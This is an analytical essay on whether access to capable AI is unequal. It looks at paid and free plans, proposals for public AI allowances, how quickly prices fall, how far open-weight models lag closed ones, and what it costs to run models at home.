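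Pupils in Seoul were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to pay. This is evidence of unequal access to paid AI, though it compares regions rather than rich and poor families, and the percentages combine cheap plans with $200 ones. Paying was also unusual everywhere, since even in Seoul five in six pupils used only free services or none.

The cost can be a burden for those who pay. A 23-year-old sociology student in Seoul told the newspaper that he had the $200 ChatGPT plan, which costs about 26 hours' pay at the minimum wage. He used it to summarise lectures, write practice questions and outline papers. People around him said it was foolish to study without paid AI.

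*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that richer people in affluent areas of the United States use AI more, while disadvantaged regions have fallen behind. It also cites Microsoft's estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the country by revenue, use AI agents.

People with the same access to AI can still use it different amounts. A farm worker may use ChatGPT less than a management consultant because farm work involves less time at a computer, even though both could use it free. Lower prices would do little to close that gap, but would do more for a small firm that wants to run agents all day and can't afford to.

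### Does paying lead to better results?

Choi Hang-sub, a sociologist at Kookmin University in Seoul, told Korea JoongAng Daily that paid AI helps students earn better marks, so a gap in grades is "inevitable" and will eventually become a gap in income. He may be right, but the survey measured payment, not grades. A pupil whose family pays for AI may also have a private tutor and a quiet place to work. Researchers could separate these effects by giving paid plans to a randomly chosen group of pupils and comparing their exam results with everyone else's. Pupils would have to sit the exams without AI, because AI can help them hand in a better essay without having learned more.

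Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has stronger evidence that AI could affect legal disputes. Having a lawyer makes people 35 percentage points less likely to be deported, according to research he cites. In another study, law professors comparing answers to complex legal questions preferred AI's answers to other professors' 75% of the time. Together these findings make it plausible that someone who can't afford a lawyer would do better with a good model.

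The evidence doesn't show that paying for better AI improves people's chances in court. People with strong cases may find lawyers more easily, which would explain part of the 35-point difference between people with and without lawyers. Lawyers also file papers on time and question witnesses, which a good written answer from AI can't do. Even if AI helps, a paid model might not help much more than a free one. The same evidence is missing for Frazier's other predictions, that people whose doctors and schools have good AI will have better health and higher test scores.

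Models on paid plans score higher on benchmarks, but not always by much. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* gives Terminal-Bench 4.1 scores of 65.2% for Neon and 57% for Hydrogen. If those results carried over to real work, a $20 subscriber using Neon would succeed at about eight more tasks in every hundred than a free user whose requests all went to Hydrogen. The gap would be larger if Google's software gave the free user Flash-Lite, or if the free user ran out of allowance halfway through a job.

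### The "token divide" and the "tokenocracy"

In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler warns that falling prices alone won't close a growing gap in access to intelligence. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone and internet services, from 2013 to 2017.

The formula for repeated attempts shows when he is likely to be right. Suppose a small firm can afford one attempt at a problem, which gives it a 30% chance of success, and a large firm can afford four, which gives it a 76% chance. If prices then fall by nine-tenths and neither firm changes its budget, the small firm can make ten attempts and the large firm 40, raising their chances to 97% and almost 100%. Cheaper AI would nearly close the gap for problems like this, which have a right answer that someone can check. It would narrow the gap much less where people compete, because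 a landlord's lawyer can always use extra computing to look for a better argument than the tenant's.

Frazier worries mainly about competition of this kind. He fears a "tokenocracy", where the people and firms that spend the most on AI get better treatment in court, better chances in life and more say in how they are governed. His example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas, who has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Her landlord uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor uses it to undercut her prices.

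That last detail was out of date, at least for ChatGPT, when Frazier published it on 27 August. OpenAI had just given free users unlimited text chats, so Maria could discuss the eviction notice for as long as she liked. She still couldn't have one of the strongest models spend hours on her case or run her supply chain.

Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a minimum amount of AI. An AI Access Fund would pay for it, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. Each person would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model, for legal help, translation or anything else. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large AI developers, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises broadband.

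Frazier insists on a choice of providers so that the scheme doesn't become a subsidy for one company. He objects for the same reason to "Universal Basic Compute", Sam Altman's suggestion that every citizen receive a monthly share of a future OpenAI model. He thinks a single private company controlling the supply would create a different sort of tokenocracy.

How much his plan would help depends on the size of the allocation. An allowance of $10 a month for about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $41 billion a year before any bulk discount. At OpenAI's October prices, each person could have Astra check 22 leases a month, or Luna more than 2,200. That is plenty for a household with an occasional legal problem, but $10 a month would not let Maria match a competitor that spends $2,000. An equal payment to everyone would also send most of the money to people who don't have her problems.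 A larger allowance for only small businesses, tenants in court and people without lawyers would cost less and be better targeted.

Having tokens also doesn't teach people how to use them. Frazier observes that people who represent themselves in court are often unsure whether and how they may use AI. Clear rules from the courts might help them more than a stronger model. His plan covers only Americans, but a $20 subscription is hardest to afford in poor countries.

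Companies have begun to lower prices for some groups. OpenAI charges less for its Go plan in some countries. Google gives college students a free year of its $20 plan and eligible scientists six months of free access to its advanced models. These offers help, but the companies choose who gets them and can withdraw them.

### Are free versions now good enough?

One reply to Wheeler and Frazier is that free AI is now better than anything people could buy in early 2024, which is very probably true for most purposes. ChatGPT's free model can reason at length before it answers, which no frontier model of early 2024 was specifically trained to do. It also has no equivalent of the cap of 40 messages every three hours that paying GPT-4 users had. Hydrogen can complete many computer tasks that GPT-4 could not have done reliably. The clearest exception is the amount of text a model can accept at once.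 A free ChatGPT account allowed 27,000 tokens in June 2026, compared with 32,000 for a subscriber in 2024 and 200,000 for Claude 3 Opus.

The reply is good when people use AI for their own purposes. Someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or learn Spanish benefits from a better free model and loses nothing if a bank has a stronger one. The reply is weaker for Maria's dispute with her landlord, or for pupils competing for a fixed number of university places, because the result depends partly on what the other side can afford.

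Free access has become worse in one way. In March 2024, anyone in a country served by Microsoft's Copilot could use GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models in the world, for free. In late 2026, the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offered better models than GPT-4 Turbo, but none included its developer's best public model.

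## How soon do the best capabilities become cheap or open?

Free chatbots have overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, so people who can't get today's best model may only have to wait. For most of them, the wait ends when its price falls far enough or a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance fell. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch, counting three input tokens for every output token. The price of the cheapest model that scored at least 33% then fell about 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and many performance levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024 and the data end in early 2025, so Epoch could not tell whether they would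 last.

These figures probably overstate how quickly useful work became cheaper, because a cheap model trained on questions like those in the test can match GPT-4's score without being as good in practice. Epoch also left out reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one costs $2 per million and uses 20,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the answer now costs 4 cents instead of 1.

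*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring the cost of running whole benchmarks. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the token price at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Hardware alone improves much more slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years.

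In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate uses whichever combination of model and reasoning setting is cheapest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall by looking at the whole market instead of the best bargains. Zhu collected about 21,000 listed prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and fitted an equation of this form:

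log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Here β is how much more a more capable model costs, and the month effect is how the price of a constant level of capability changes over time. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (margin of error 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the last seven months. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the prices of individual models fell only 7% a year. Most of the improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same.

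A buyer can switch to the cheapest suitable model, so Zhu's average understates how much buyers can save. But the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025 also fell by only 37% a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the lowest band of scores on the science questions fell at a similar rate, 1.7-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold. The most likely explanation is that a capability becomes much cheaper soon after it first appears, and has little further to fall once it costs almost nothing.

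Zhu also tried to measure the price of a finished task, but could not establish that it had fallen. Zhu had data on how many tokens each model uses per task from only a single measurement in summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Some versions of the calculation show a rise and others a fall, and the margin of error always includes no change. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

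### How far open models trail

Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its capability index and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

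That rule is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro came out five months earlier and scores 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

The true lag is probably longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. Epoch AI also counts only models with enough public results, and companies keep some of their best models private for weeks or months. Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

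The lag has not been shrinking overall. Epoch earlier found that it averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. Some models take much longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4.

### Running a model at home

To run a downloaded model, a computer has to hold all the weights in memory, and the space they take up is simple to estimate:

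memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish model weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but slightly reduces quality.

| Open model | Parameters (billions) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Phi 4 | 14 | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 470 GB | 118 GB |
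| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 810 GB | 203 GB |

The prompt also takes up some memory, and a very long one takes up much more. Gaming graphics cards typically have between 8 and 32 GB, so many home computers can run Gemma 2 9B or Phi 4, but the two larger models need a server or several expensive cards. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to store all 235 billion.

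Most of the best open models are too large to run on a gaming computer, so the four-month lag applies to companies that can rent servers. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI found a lag of up to a year.

### One job at GPT-4's price

Suppose a charity wants AI to draft replies to 10,000 letters. Each letter and its instructions total 1,500 tokens, and each reply is 500 tokens. The table shows the cost with GPT-4 and with several later models. The prices and comparisons come from Epoch AI's published data, except those for GPT-6 Luna.

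| Model | Date of price | Cost of 10,000 replies | Compared with GPT-4 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $750 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $300 | better |
| Gemma 2 9B (open) | June 2024 | $2.60 | at least as good in users' ratings |
| Phi 4 (open) | December 2024 | $2.40 | better at science, mathematics and code, slightly worse on general knowledge |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $3.60 | better at science, code and general knowledge |
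| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | $4.00 | very probably much better |

The price of this job fell about 300-fold in 21 months and then stopped falling. By late 2026 the charity would still pay a few dollars, as at the end of 2024, but could get a far better model. The $4 estimate for Luna uses the October prices that OpenAI charged some large customers. If Luna reasoned before each reply and wrote four times as many tokens, the job would cost $11.50.

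Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 are both small enough to run at home. In blind comparisons of chatbots' answers, people rated Gemma at least as highly as GPT-4. By that measure, a model that runs at home matched GPT-4 in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. But people often prefer an answer for its style, and Gemma scores 120 on Epoch AI's capability index, below GPT-4's 126. A safer date for the match is December 2024, when Microsoft released Phi 4. Even Phi 4 scored below GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably because a small model can store fewer facts.

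Running the job on the charity's own computer would save little money. If the computer generated 50 tokens a second and drew 400 watts, the job would take about 28 hours and use roughly $2 of electricity. But the letters would never leave the building, and no company could raise the price, close the account or withdraw the model.

### Early 2024 capability by the three standards

Anyone can try a model as good as GPT-4, since the main free chatbots are better than that.

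People can also rely on this level of capability. At Phi 4's December 2024 price, the 120 messages a day that GPT-4's cap allowed would cost 3 cents a day, or about $7 for a working year, assuming 2,000 tokens a message. That is less than 0.4% of a $2,000 annual income, compared with 12% for a ChatGPT subscription. Long conversations could cost several times more and still be affordable. Because the weights are public, a company in a country that OpenAI doesn't serve can offer the model there. Those still left out are mainly people without a suitable device, electricity or an internet connection.

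For most purposes, AI as capable as the systems of early 2024 also meets the standard that anyone can run it, provided they can buy or rent a suitable computer. The exceptions are the most demanding tasks those systems could handle. For example, Claude 3 Opus accepted prompts of 200,000 tokens, and few home computers have enough memory for that.

### Is a short lag enough?

If every capability follows the same path as GPT-4's, high prices and vetting only delay access, and people will be able to run today's best capabilities on their own computers in a year or two. That conclusion depends on what people with earlier access can do in the meantime, how expensive the best systems become, and whether developers keep publishing model weights.

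When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If time horizons double with every five points, as Naam assumed, the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open ones (2^(8/5) ≈ 3). In March 2024, Yi-34B, then one of the stronger open models, was about 9 points behind GPT-4. By this rough comparison, open models were about as far behind in ability in early 2026 as in March 2024.

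*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the same thing for a single model. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by that June.

Whether a four-month lag matters depends on the use. A clinic that translates its discharge instructions with an open model is not harmed by a bank having had the same ability four months earlier. But four months is a very long time for someone defending a computer network, because a model can write a working attack in half an hour. It is also a long time for a company competing with AI developers that use their own unreleased models to speed up their research. If the lag is permanent, the same few organisations always have the better model.

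Cost is a harder problem for the optimistic view. Gundlach and colleagues found that although the price of a fixed capability was falling, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle running o3 on ARC-AGI at a high setting.

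The time until a new capability becomes affordable depends on its starting price P, the budget B of the person who wants it, and the factor r by which prices fall each year:

years to wait = log(P/B) / log(r)

The table applies this to a task that costs $100 with the best system, for someone who can pay $1. It applies each estimate to the cost of the whole task, although the first and last are for prices per token.

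| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years until the task costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median to early 2025 | 50-fold | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Zhu, whole market | 1.7-fold | 9 |

The wait also gets longer if each new generation starts at a higher price. If the cost of the best systems triples every year while the price of existing capabilities falls 10-fold a year, each year's best system takes about six months longer to reach $1 than the last. If the cost rises 18-fold a year instead, it takes 15 months longer. GPT-4 launched at a few cents a question, so its price had much less far to fall than that of a system that costs hundreds of dollars a task.

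Redwood Research replies that the bills are rising because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that when frontier models work at the limit of their ability, on tasks they complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that this share has not grown. Epoch AI, responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that harder tasks often take more steps and so cost more to run, however good the training.

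Redwood's reply is convincing for an employer in a rich country, who would happily pay 3% of a salary. It is less reassuring for people with low wages, because AI can be cheap compared with the labour it replaces and still be too expensive for much of the world. If a task takes an American programmer ten hours at $60 an hour, 3% of the cost is $18. Someone who earns $2,000 a year would have to work more than two days to pay for one attempt, which has a 50% chance of failing.

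Open models exist only because some developers choose to publish their weights, and those developers can stop. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's leading model of April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but later withheld those of Qwen 3.6 Plus. A company that has spent heavily on training has good reason to charge for the model, and governments worried about cyberattacks may press it to keep the weights private.

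So far other developers have filled the gap. In the same month as Muse Spark, Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 and Google published Gemma 4. One strong developer is enough to keep the lag short, so a sudden end to open models is unlikely. But the lag could grow quickly if the last two or three developers stopped releasing open models, or if closed companies managed to stop others from training on their models' answers. Even then, people would still have the capability of early 2024, because they have already downloaded models that match it and developers can't take those back.
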